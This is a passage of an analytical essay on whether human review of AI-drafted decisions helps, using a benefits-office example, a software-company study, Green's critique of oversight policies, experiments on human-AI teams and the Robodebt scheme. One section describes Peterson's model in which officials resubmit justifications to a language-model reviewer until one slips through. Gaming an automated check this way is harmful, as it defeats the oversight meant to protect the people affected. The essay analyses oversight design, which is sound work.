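The benefits office is an example of what can happen if an organisation speeds up drafting without changing the review. Its ten reviewers spend 16 minutes on each draft, so together they can check 300 a day. Suppose the AI system works so well that the office takes over claims from two neighbouring towns, and 900 drafts arrive each day.

If the reviewers still spend 16 minutes on each draft, 600 more drafts pile up every day. After 20 working days 12,000 are waiting, which is 40 days' work, so someone whose draft arrives on day 20 will get a letter around day 60. After a year of 250 working days the backlog is 150,000 drafts, or two years' work. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend only 5 minutes and 20 seconds on each draft, because they have 4,800 minutes a day between them.

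The office could hire 20 more reviewers, but at $50,000 each they would cost $1 million a year. It could also check every refusal but only some of the awards. If a fifth of the drafts are refusals, as before, there are 180 a day, and reading each one for the full 16 minutes takes 48 hours in total. The remaining 32 hours of reviewers' time cover 120 of the 720 awards, or one in six.

Selective checking may catch no more errors than a brief check of every draft. If the system gets 5% of drafts wrong, spread evenly, 45 of the 900 contain an error. The reviewers would see 15 of those in their 300 files and, at their usual detection rate of 60%, correct nine. If they spent five minutes on each of the 900 instead, they would also correct nine with a detection rate of only 20%. Selective checking is better if errors cluster in the files the office selects, or if a wrong refusal does much more harm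 than a wrong award, which seems likely when the claimant could lose a home.

Software teams already have this problem. The programmer Ronacher (2026) points out in *The Final Bottleneck* that if work arrives faster than people can finish it, the only remedies are to slow its arrival or drop some of it. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Another project, Pi, automatically closes proposals from people its maintainers do not already trust. But a benefits office cannot turn away a family just because 300 others came first that day.

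The best evidence on what a company does instead comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

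The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effects of stable differences between developers and of anything that affected everyone at once.

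| Measure | Before the AI drive | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 100 (index) | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers | 100 (index) | 150 |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

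Output doubled, but the number of reviewers did not grow as fast. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on a larger number of pull requests than before, but the typical reviewer handled the extra load mainly by approving without comment.

Delays also rose, roughly in line with the arithmetic. He and colleagues found that, among pull requests that received a substantive human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours or so at first, at least 114 at the peak, and still at least 73 or so in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay peaked and then fell because more of the work bypassed careful human review.

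Supporters of redesigning or removing human review can point out that no obvious disaster followed when it declined. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-written code, but they also opened a similar number of extra new features, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than repairing damage. If human review had been catching many serious errors that software missed, you might expect reverts to rise as review declined.

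That inference is weak, though. Reverts and quick fixes miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and the researchers say they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company also replaced much of its human review with automated review, so the results cannot show what would have happened if it had stopped checking.

The productivity gain is uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and the study's preferred estimate of the gain at April 2026 levels of use is 1.46 times, well below the raw doubling. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. The company had generous budgets and many new code repositories, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper limit than an average.

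Other evidence points in a similar direction, but less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code repositories of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no traceable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI received no explicit review before contributors closed them.

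Review does not always slow AI-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than comparable human ones. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in its sample merged faster on average than people's. It suggests that the agents' changes may have been smaller and more focused. An organisation should therefore measure its own review queue before deciding that review is holding it back.

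### What oversight costs

Review also costs money. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites an estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.

The estimate originally comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) and covers only costs that vary with how much the agent does. It leaves out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Charges for the AI model itself account for another 20 to 25%. McKinsey bases these figures on its own analysis and names no banks.

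Oversight can be expensive even when people check only a minority of cases. For agents that sign up new bank customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. On its figures, halving the cost of oversight would save 35 to 37.5% of variable costs, compared with 10 to 12.5% from halving the model charges. McKinsey advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need an expert, and to simplify the reviews that remain.

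Oversight can make up a large share of the cost without being expensive. If one run uses $3 of a reviewer's time and $1 of computing, oversight makes up 75% of the cost. If the computing falls to 20 cents, that share rises to 94%, even though the reviewer costs the same. In McKinsey's own illustration, the full cost of opening a bank account falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30, with two to four teams of people still providing oversight. A bank that can save 80% while keeping its reviewers has less financial reason to dismiss them.

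The benefits office spends $500,000 a year on ten reviewers who check 75,000 files, or about $6.67 a file. Whether that is good value depends on how many errors they catch and how much harm each error would have done.

### The failures that reengineering's founders admitted

Many companies took Hammer's advice, and many regretted it. Balachandran's *Business Process Reengineering* cites a survey which found that 69% of American companies had some reengineering initiative in 1994. According to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, the movement's three most influential founders, Hammer, James Champy and Thomas Davenport, all publicly apologised from 1995 onwards, saying in much the same terms that they had forgotten about people.

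Davenport recalled advising the telephone company Pacific Bell when it announced that reengineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. He knew its new processes were nowhere near complete enough to show how many people the work would need. A benefits office that dismisses its reviewers before testing the replacement would make the same mistake.

Critics often add that 70% of reengineering projects failed, but this figure is poorly supported. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* traces it to a 1993 book in which Hammer and Champy gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50 to 70% of organisations did not achieve the dramatic results they intended. By that standard, a company that aimed to cut costs by 75% and managed 30% would count as a failure. Entrepreneur's *Debunked* describes how the passage became a myth about organisational change in general. strategy+business goes further,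 claiming that 70% or more of projects made matters worse, but does not name the studies behind the claim. It is safer to conclude that disappointing results were common than to give a failure rate.

The reasons reengineering projects failed are more useful than the failure rate. Hammer had called reengineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result" and ruled out small, cautious steps. The magazine strategy+business objects that half the work of writing software is finding and fixing errors, and that a company following Hammer's advice leaves no time for this. If the benefits office switched to its new process overnight, claimants would be the ones to discover the faults.

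Hammer defended himself in an interview with Personnel Today, saying that more of the companies he had met had succeeded than failed, and that many of the failures were just redundancies or new technology under a reengineering label. He also conceded that redesigning processes was not nearly enough without changes in measurement, culture and organisational structure. His claim about mislabelled failures is too convenient, because supporters of reengineering could use it to disown any failed project. But Pacific Bell does fit his description, since it announced the redundancies before it had the redesign.

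Advocates of redesign now have a better reply. They can still ask, as Hammer did, what a process is for, but drop his all-or-nothing method and change a review in stages, correcting faults as they appear. They can also object that their critics' comparison is unfair. When a family waits 60 days for a letter under an existing review, nobody announces that the review has failed, because the delay isn't tied to a project or a launch date.

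### What leaves with the staff

A second objection is that an organisation loses what its reviewers know when they leave. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* warns of "surge-and-retreat", in which rapid AI-driven redundancies cause service to collapse and force the bank to return to human support. Indiana's benefits automation went wrong in a similar way.

Supporters of redesign can reply that a new process can still use this knowledge. Mutual Benefit Life's case managers could still call on a senior underwriter or a doctor for a difficult application. The benefits office could assign four of its ten reviewers to the hardest claims, three to appeals, and three to studying patterns in the AI system's mistakes. The reviewers might put their experience to better use there than in checking 30 mostly correct drafts a day.

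Supporters of redesigning or removing the review can also argue that keeping it will not preserve knowledge of the rules for long, because future reviewers will no longer learn them by drafting decisions.

Both replies assume that the office will use the time it saves to improve oversight, not to cut staff. Hammer's most famous result was a 75% reduction in headcount, and a director who has paid for an AI system will want to show a saving. strategy+business reports that executives liked staff reductions because they were the easiest result to measure. A promise to move reviewers to better work is unreliable unless the budget already includes their new posts.

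### Redesigning a check and deleting it

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same word for redesigning a check and removing it. Ford redesigned its check by eliminating invoices and most of the clerks, but it still sent back deliveries that had no order and still made no payment without a receipt. A company that dismissed the same clerks and paid every invoice would have saved even more, but only until its suppliers realised they could bill it for goods they had not delivered.

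The difference is easier to see one error at a time.

| What the reviewers do now | If the office redesigns the check | If the office deletes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a one-off back payment that the draft counts as monthly income | The form asks about one-off payments, and the software holds the draft until the claimant answers | The claimant receives a wrong refusal and has to appeal |
| Stop approving when the software misreads a new form | An alarm halts all letters if the refusal rate jumps, and a named manager must restart them | Wrong letters go out until appeals reveal the fault |
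| Notice matching handwriting on several rent receipts | A small team compares receipts across claims every week | The office pays the false claims |

Redesigned checks can fail too. Claimants may misunderstand the new question, and an alarm for sudden jumps will miss an error that grows slowly. The office has to test each new check against the error it is meant to stop, just as it would test the reviewers.

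Some checks are easier to redesign than others. Hammer suggested asking whether a manager's signature on a purchase request is a control or a decision, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500. One manufacturer he describes let its units buy inexpensive items directly from approved suppliers with a bank card, then compared the card records with its accounts at the end of each month. Its old purchasing procedure had often cost more than the goods. The monthly check works for stationery because a mistaken purchase is cheap and the company can recover from it, but a monthly check on refused housing claims would come too late for a family that had already lost its home.

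In The Business Times, Pan argues that human oversight should depend on risk, with people judging rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients while agents assemble documents on their own. But he accepts that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if the person there seldom intervenes. For example, a reviewer who changes only one refusal in 500 may still have to explain the rest.

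Organisations are sometimes right to delete a check. Hammer describes an insurance company whose regional offices regularly sent reports to headquarters, where staff filed them without ever using them, so nobody needed a replacement. But organisations can also effectively delete a check without deciding to, by keeping it in place and giving reviewers too little time to do it. If the benefits office keeps all ten reviewers and sends them 900 drafts a day, every letter will still carry a reviewer's name, and claimants will reasonably assume that somebody read their file carefully.

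## The case that human review is the wrong safeguard

People who hold the third position think that having one person look at one decision gives weak protection against an AI system's mistakes, whether the review process is decades old or new. Claimants who see a reviewer's name on a letter have some reason to trust it, but people who hold this position think that trust is part of the problem. They also argue that the reviewer's presence helps organisations adopt systems they ought to reject.

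Green (2022) makes this argument about the public sector in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. His main examples are risk scores and facial recognition, not systems that draft letters. He uses "human oversight" to mean human review, where a person exercises judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He wants governments to stop accepting a reviewer as sufficient reason to use an algorithm, but he does not want them to dismiss their reviewers and let algorithms decide alone.

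### What governments expect of reviewers

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. They include 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by what they require of the overseer.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that an agency makes "solely" by automated means. Green thinks agencies can easily avoid these rules, because on a literal reading any nominal human involvement is enough. An agency could comply by paying someone to click "approve". Some of the laws let people ask for human review after an automated decision, but many people will not know they have this right, and the decision may cause harm before anyone reviews it.

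Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion, meaning that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm. Green objects that people tend to use this freedom badly. They have trouble telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, but typically to jail defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

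The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. Judges can already disagree with the algorithm, with the results just described. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its mistakes. He also cites research showing that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

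He attributes much of this to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the "ironies of automation". An organisation adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check it. Checking can also be harder than doing the original work. A reviewer in the benefits office has to calculate a claimant's income and, if the draft gives a different figure, work out which is wrong.

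Some evidence counts against Green's argument. He mentions, in half a sentence, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect were able to override many of an algorithm's errors. This result matters because it shows that some reviewers can correct an algorithm under some conditions, and an office needs to know whether its own reviewers can.

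### How review can protect a bad system

Green's second criticism is that required review makes faulty systems look acceptable. A court or council worries less about an algorithm when it hears that a human will make the final decision, even though the algorithm is no better.

Green gives the example of *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. Because it was concerned about errors and bias, it required the scores to come with a list of warnings and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score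 that isn't allowed to change any.

Green finds a similar problem in guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of healthy oversight. He thinks that if an algorithm is so unreliable that staff must regularly overrule it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office have to correct one draft in five. The director could return the software to its supplier, but having reviewers makes it easier for the director to keep the software and cite their corrections as proof that the safeguard works.

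Perfect reviewers could correct every mistaken facial recognition match, but critics who think police should not track people this way would still object to the correct ones. Good review might even make these critics' job harder, because the police could point to it as quality control. Their objection is to what the system is for, so measuring reviewers' accuracy cannot answer it.

The claim that review legitimises bad systems is harder to prove than Green's first claim. He shows that courts and agencies cited human discretion when they defended controversial tools, but not that they would have rejected the tools if human review had not been an option. Some might have used them without any review.

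### The nearest person takes the blame

Review can also protect the people who chose the system by giving the public someone else to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

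One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Faced with many alarms at once, they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

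Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed human error. When the official report came out, an Associated Press story opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known about the blocked pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had cut corners on valve tests to save money. The public heard much less about them or the people who designed the control room.

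In a more recent case, police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false match by facial recognition software. According to Green, all three companies behind the technology immediately blamed the officers. The police chief later blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

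The same could happen in the benefits office. If ten reviewers receive 900 drafts a day, they have about five minutes for each. If a family loses its home because of a wrong refusal, the file will show which reviewer approved the refusal but not who set the workload, so a step meant to establish responsibility will place it on the wrong person.

This is a good argument against blaming reviewers for an impossible job, but a weaker one for abolishing their approval. If the office removes the reviewer's name from the letter, the director's name does not automatically replace it, and the claimant's lawyer may find that nobody can explain the decision. Green does not want to excuse reviewers completely. He thinks their responsibility should depend on whether anyone could reasonably expect them to catch the error and whether the agency should have been using the system. His proposal would also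 require leaders to justify the system in public before using it, which would create a record of who chose it and what they knew.

### Testing reviewers

Many experiments bear on whether people can oversee algorithms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. This produced 370 results, which the paper converted to a common scale called Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores typically vary.

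| What the researchers compared | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for open-ended creative tasks | +0.19 (could be chance) |

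People did considerably better with AI than without it, as the first row shows, which helps explain why combining the two is popular. But an office that already has an AI system needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the system alone. Adding a person made the results worse on average when the AI was better than the person, as Green would expect, but the combination outperformed both when the person was better.

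Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference. It used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. So for every 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

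The hotel review figures also show how much damage wrong overrides can do. If the people corrected 40% of the AI's mistakes but ended up at 69% accuracy, they must also have overturned about 20% of its correct answers. A study that reported only the share of mistakes they corrected would have made them look useful.

The benefits office could therefore ask its reviewers to decide a few hundred old claims without seeing the AI's drafts, then compare their accuracy with the system's. If the reviewers do better, the pooled results give some reason to expect that review will help. If the system does better, the office should suspect that review will do harm. Before acting, though, it should check whether reviewers catch particular errors, because those who are less accurate overall may still be very good at noticing a one-off back payment.

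These averages may not hold in a particular organisation. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers estimate that almost all of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The participants included doctors, students and people paid to do small online tasks. People checking an AI that is wrong 27% of the time also have many errors to find, whereas a reviewer whose system is wrong on 2% of files will mostly see correct drafts and may stop looking for errors.

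The experiments were also published by June 2023, so few can have tested anything like the language models that offices use now. If newer systems outperform reviewers by a wider margin, the table suggests that reviewers will do more harm than they used to. But checking several paragraphs of persuasive reasons for refusing a claim is a different task from checking a label on a picture, and reviewers may respond to them differently.

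Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's answer and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference in these experiments. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their results were positive on average, but there were too few to rule out chance. This offers a little encouragement to people who want to redesign review and not just add explanations to it.

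### Do people really defer to machines?

Green's summary of the research gives automation bias a large role, but some experiments do not clearly support this. In one, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people put special trust in machines, the first group should have followed the prediction more readily, but the researchers found no evidence that it did.

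A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

Police officers also seem to follow AI recommendations selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. The researchers concluded that officers do not blindly trust AI, so they might be able to correct faulty recommendations, but that a fair AI system may not correct the officers' own biases.

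None of this does much to strengthen the case for human review. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office suspects that most lodgers are lying, and so may carefully check each draft that awards a lodger money but barely look at the refusals. The reviewer isn't deferring to the machine, but the review still doesn't help a lodger who was wrongly refused. The office may also be misled if it measures only the overall detection rate, because reviewers could catch most wrong awards and miss most wrong refusals.

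Using AI over a long period may also change people's behaviour. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a social psychologist describes his own research on people who used AI assistance repeatedly. Systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on them were less able to notice even obvious errors. Spatola reports this in an opinion article without sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is weaker evidence than the pooled experiments. But if he is right, a short trial will overestimate how well reviewers catch errors, because it will end before they have learned to trust the system.

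### What it is worth to review one case

An organisation can combine these considerations to estimate the value of having a person review a case, compared with letting the AI system's decision stand:

*net value* = *p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *o* × *M* − *k* − *w*

The first part is the harm that the reviewer prevents, which is the share of decisions that are wrong (*p*) times the detection rate (*d*) times the loss from each error (*L*). The second part is the harm that the reviewer does by overturning correct decisions, where *o* is the share of correct decisions overturned and *M* is the loss each time. The last two terms are the cost of the reviewer's labour (*k*) and the loss from the delay (*w*).

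A hypothetical agency has more expensive reviewers than the benefits office. Its AI system gets 2% of cases wrong, and each error costs $5,000. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors, which prevents an average of $40 of harm per case. They also wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, losing $1,000 each time, or an average of $9.80 per case. After subtracting $15 for labour and $5 for delay, the average net benefit of a review is $10.20.

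Now suppose the agency falls behind and tells its reviewers to hurry. The labour cost falls by two-thirds, to $5 a case, but the detection rate drops to 15%. The reviewers then prevent only $15 of harm, and each review, which was worthwhile before, loses $4.80.

| Kind of review | Harm prevented | Harm from wrong overrides | Labour and delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $40.00 | $9.80 | $20 | +$10.20 |
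| Hurried | $15.00 | $9.80 | $10 | −$4.80 |
| Careful, but the system makes half as many errors | $20.00 | $9.90 | $20 | −$9.90 |
| Hurried, but each error costs $20,000 | $60.00 | $9.80 | $10 | +$40.20 |

With the costs in the first row, reviewers must catch at least 29.8% of errors to be worth having. An agency that has never measured what share of errors its reviewers catch therefore doesn't know whether its review helps or harms.

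As the third row shows, review loses value when the system improves, even if the reviewers are as good as before. This supports Green's view that the system itself deserves more attention. Without review, errors cost the agency an average of $100 per case. Halving the error rate would save $50 per case, almost five times what careful review is worth.

The last row supports keeping review. When a family could lose its home because of an error, even hurried review may be worth having. Careful review would be better still, at $130.20 per case. These figures fit Pan's advice to match human oversight to risk.

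The formula leaves out several benefits of review, including having a person who can explain the decision and helping people to appeal. It also treats each case separately. If the software misreads a new form, hundreds of similar errors may arrive in one morning, and the first reviewer who notices can prevent the rest. An office that calculates a loss of $4.80 has a reason to change its review, but it still has to decide who will do these other jobs.

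### Approving the system before using it

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would move most of the scrutiny to the decision to adopt an algorithm for high-stakes use.

The agency would first ask whether anyone should use an algorithm for this purpose. Green thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition and predictive policing, are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm becomes. If the proposed use is not ruled out, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on transparent and rigorous tests, which should be stricter when mistakes would do more harm.

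| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is not very trustworthy** | People decide, and may use the algorithm if research shows that it helps them | People decide without the algorithm |
| **The algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, and may use the algorithm if research shows that it helps them |

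The benefits office would probably have to split its work between these categories. Calculating a payment from a verified income requires little discretion, so a well-tested system could do it with few reviewers. Green warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the decisions worse. Deciding whether to excuse a lodger whose landlord has died requires more judgement, so a person should do it, perhaps without seeing the system's recommendation.

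If the agency wanted to combine people and an algorithm, it would have to test the combination first. Green suggests starting with members of the public in online experiments, which are quick and do no harm if they go wrong. Researchers would then try the most promising design with real officials, still outside live cases. The agency would adopt the system only if these tests suggested that it would improve decisions and that staff could oversee it. It would then have to monitor how staff used the system, for instance by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group.

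Elected representatives or the public would then decide. For local government, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A department must publish a report on the technology, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them.

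Defenders of existing oversight want a manager who would remove reviewers to prove that the system is safe without them, while Green wants an agency that would rely on reviewers to prove that they catch errors. An office could easily be unable to prove either. According to his table, people should then keep making the decisions themselves until the agency has better evidence, so anyone who quotes Green in support of removing review has misunderstood him.

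### Rules that insiders can learn

A formal approval process may be vulnerable to the people it is supposed to control. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) considers what happens when a government builds careful procedures for checking AI-assisted decisions and then loses power to people who want to abuse those procedures. Stable rules and detailed records help outsiders spot obvious violations, but they also help insiders learn what will pass the checks.

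Peterson imagines an executive who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. Human officials might refuse to help, as O'Keefe also argues. If a language model does the review instead, the executive's staff can revise and resubmit a justification until it passes.

In his mathematical model, each attempt independently has a chance *q* of passing review and doing lasting damage, so the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1%, staff who try 20 versions at each of ten decision points make 200 attempts and have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If they can try only two versions at each point, the chance falls to 18%.

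In Peterson's model, making decisions easier to audit always reduces the risk of abuse, while making the rules for approving them uniform helps insiders reuse a trick that worked once. Governments often introduce the two together, so the same reform can make abuse harder at first and easier later. Peterson recommends limiting how many versions officials can try, keeping the people who test compliance separate from those who carry out policy, and making harmful decisions quick to reverse. The model contains no data, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is.

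The argument applies to Green's proposal as well as to reviewers with a checklist. Agencies that learn what kind of report gets a council's approval will write that kind of report. A less trustworthy director would also inherit a system that the council approved under their predecessor.

Green could reply that a public vote is harder to rehearse for than an automated check. Councillors change their minds, opponents can speak at the meeting, and an agency cannot quietly submit 200 versions. Under his first question, a council could also reject a system because of what a future government might do with it. But I don't expect this to solve the problem of the inherited system unless approvals expire and the new director has to seek approval again.

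### Waiting for approval

Prior approval may also take too long. According to Pahlka, federal rules with public comment take four years on average, and Green recommends this procedure for state and federal agencies. Thousands of claimants could wait longer for their money as a result. Suppliers also update their models often. If every update required a new vote, the office could never install one. Without new votes, the system in use might no longer be the one the council approved.

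Green would require approval only for uses above a certain level of risk, so an agency could adopt software to sort its post without a vote. His preliminary experiments with the public are quick, and a city council can decide much faster than a federal agency can make a rule. He could also argue that if an agency skips testing because it is too slow, it will in effect be testing the system on claimants.

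These replies work better for a city than for a national government. They also help little with housing refusals, which would be above almost any sensible threshold. An agency could reduce the delay by asking for approval of a defined range of changes, such as any update that makes no more errors than the current version on a fixed set of old claims. It would then need a new vote only to use the system for something else or to adopt an update that failed the test.

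### Bad reviewers or bad working conditions

Another objection is that Green blames human limits for what may be the fault of employers. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and managers' approval can make it rational for staff to accept whatever the system produces. A reviewer who questions a draft falls behind on the target. In the example above, the same reviewers' detection rate fell from 40% to 15% because of the agency's instructions.

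If this is the main problem, the office could fix it by giving reviewers more time and rewarding them for finding errors. It could also have them write down a preliminary decision before they see the AI's draft. Green himself cites evidence that this last step can improve how people work with algorithms. He also thinks it worth testing whether training staff or requiring written reasons for overrides helps.

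But Green doubts that better conditions will be enough. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and people must still check a system that may be better at the task than they are. Many participants in the pooled experiments had no backlog or anxious manager, and they still often made the AI's results worse. Green would also say that well-rested reviewers cannot make an unjust system acceptable. If an employer has promised better conditions, he would want evidence that it provided them before anyone relied on the review.

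The benefits office could test much of this disagreement in a few weeks by planting the same errors in two batches of files, then giving some reviewers 16 minutes per file and others five. If only the reviewers with more time catch most of the errors, the workload is a large part of the problem. If both groups miss most of them, more time will not help, and Green is probably right about that office.

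## What happened when public agencies cut or kept review

A trial with planted errors lasts a few weeks, but some public agencies have changed what their officials check for years at a time, in decisions about real people's money. Inquiries, auditors and courts later worked out the results. Agencies in Australia and Michigan stopped having officials check certain decisions. Officials in the Netherlands kept checking, but the harm continued.

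### What Australia's compliance officers did

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Long before the scheme, the Department of Human Services was looking for overpayments by comparing the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Glenn (2017), then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that this comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department investigated roughly the 20,000 with the highest risk.

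Officials treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to give more detail about what it had paid. The department might demand money only after these steps. This account comes from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. The Commission's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

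Robodebt dropped most of these steps. The department treated the employer's figure as enough to establish a debt unless the person could disprove it. It also stopped using its legal powers to get records from employers and left the people it was accusing to get them instead. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

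In Baum and Laux's terms, the department had replaced a gate with a switch. Previously, an officer had to do some work before there was a debt, but under the new process the debt went ahead unless someone stopped it. The person best placed to do that might have moved house and never seen the letter. Only about 40% of people made contact in pilots in 2015, so the department had reason to expect that most people would not intervene.

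The officers' limited time had also protected people, though apparently not by design. They could handle only 20,000 files a year, so the department had to pick the strongest cases. The Royal Commission thought these reviews had probably found most of the overpaid money in the years they covered. Many of the other 280,000 discrepancies were not debts, though a manager could easily have mistaken them for a backlog. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, 39 times the number of files officers could handle in a year.

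### How averaging made false debts

Australian law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but employers reported income to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole financial year. Robodebt divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, for a total of A$13,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's record covers the whole year, the system spreads the A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights and attributes A$500 to each, including the 13 when she had no work.

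Under a hypothetical rule, her benefits would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the system would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, and a 10% penalty would bring the debt to A$2,860.

The employer's total in this example is correct, so rechecking it would not reveal the mistake. A compliance officer who asked the employer when the employee had worked would have found the mistake immediately. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, and officials had used it before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person had agreed that it matched their real income.

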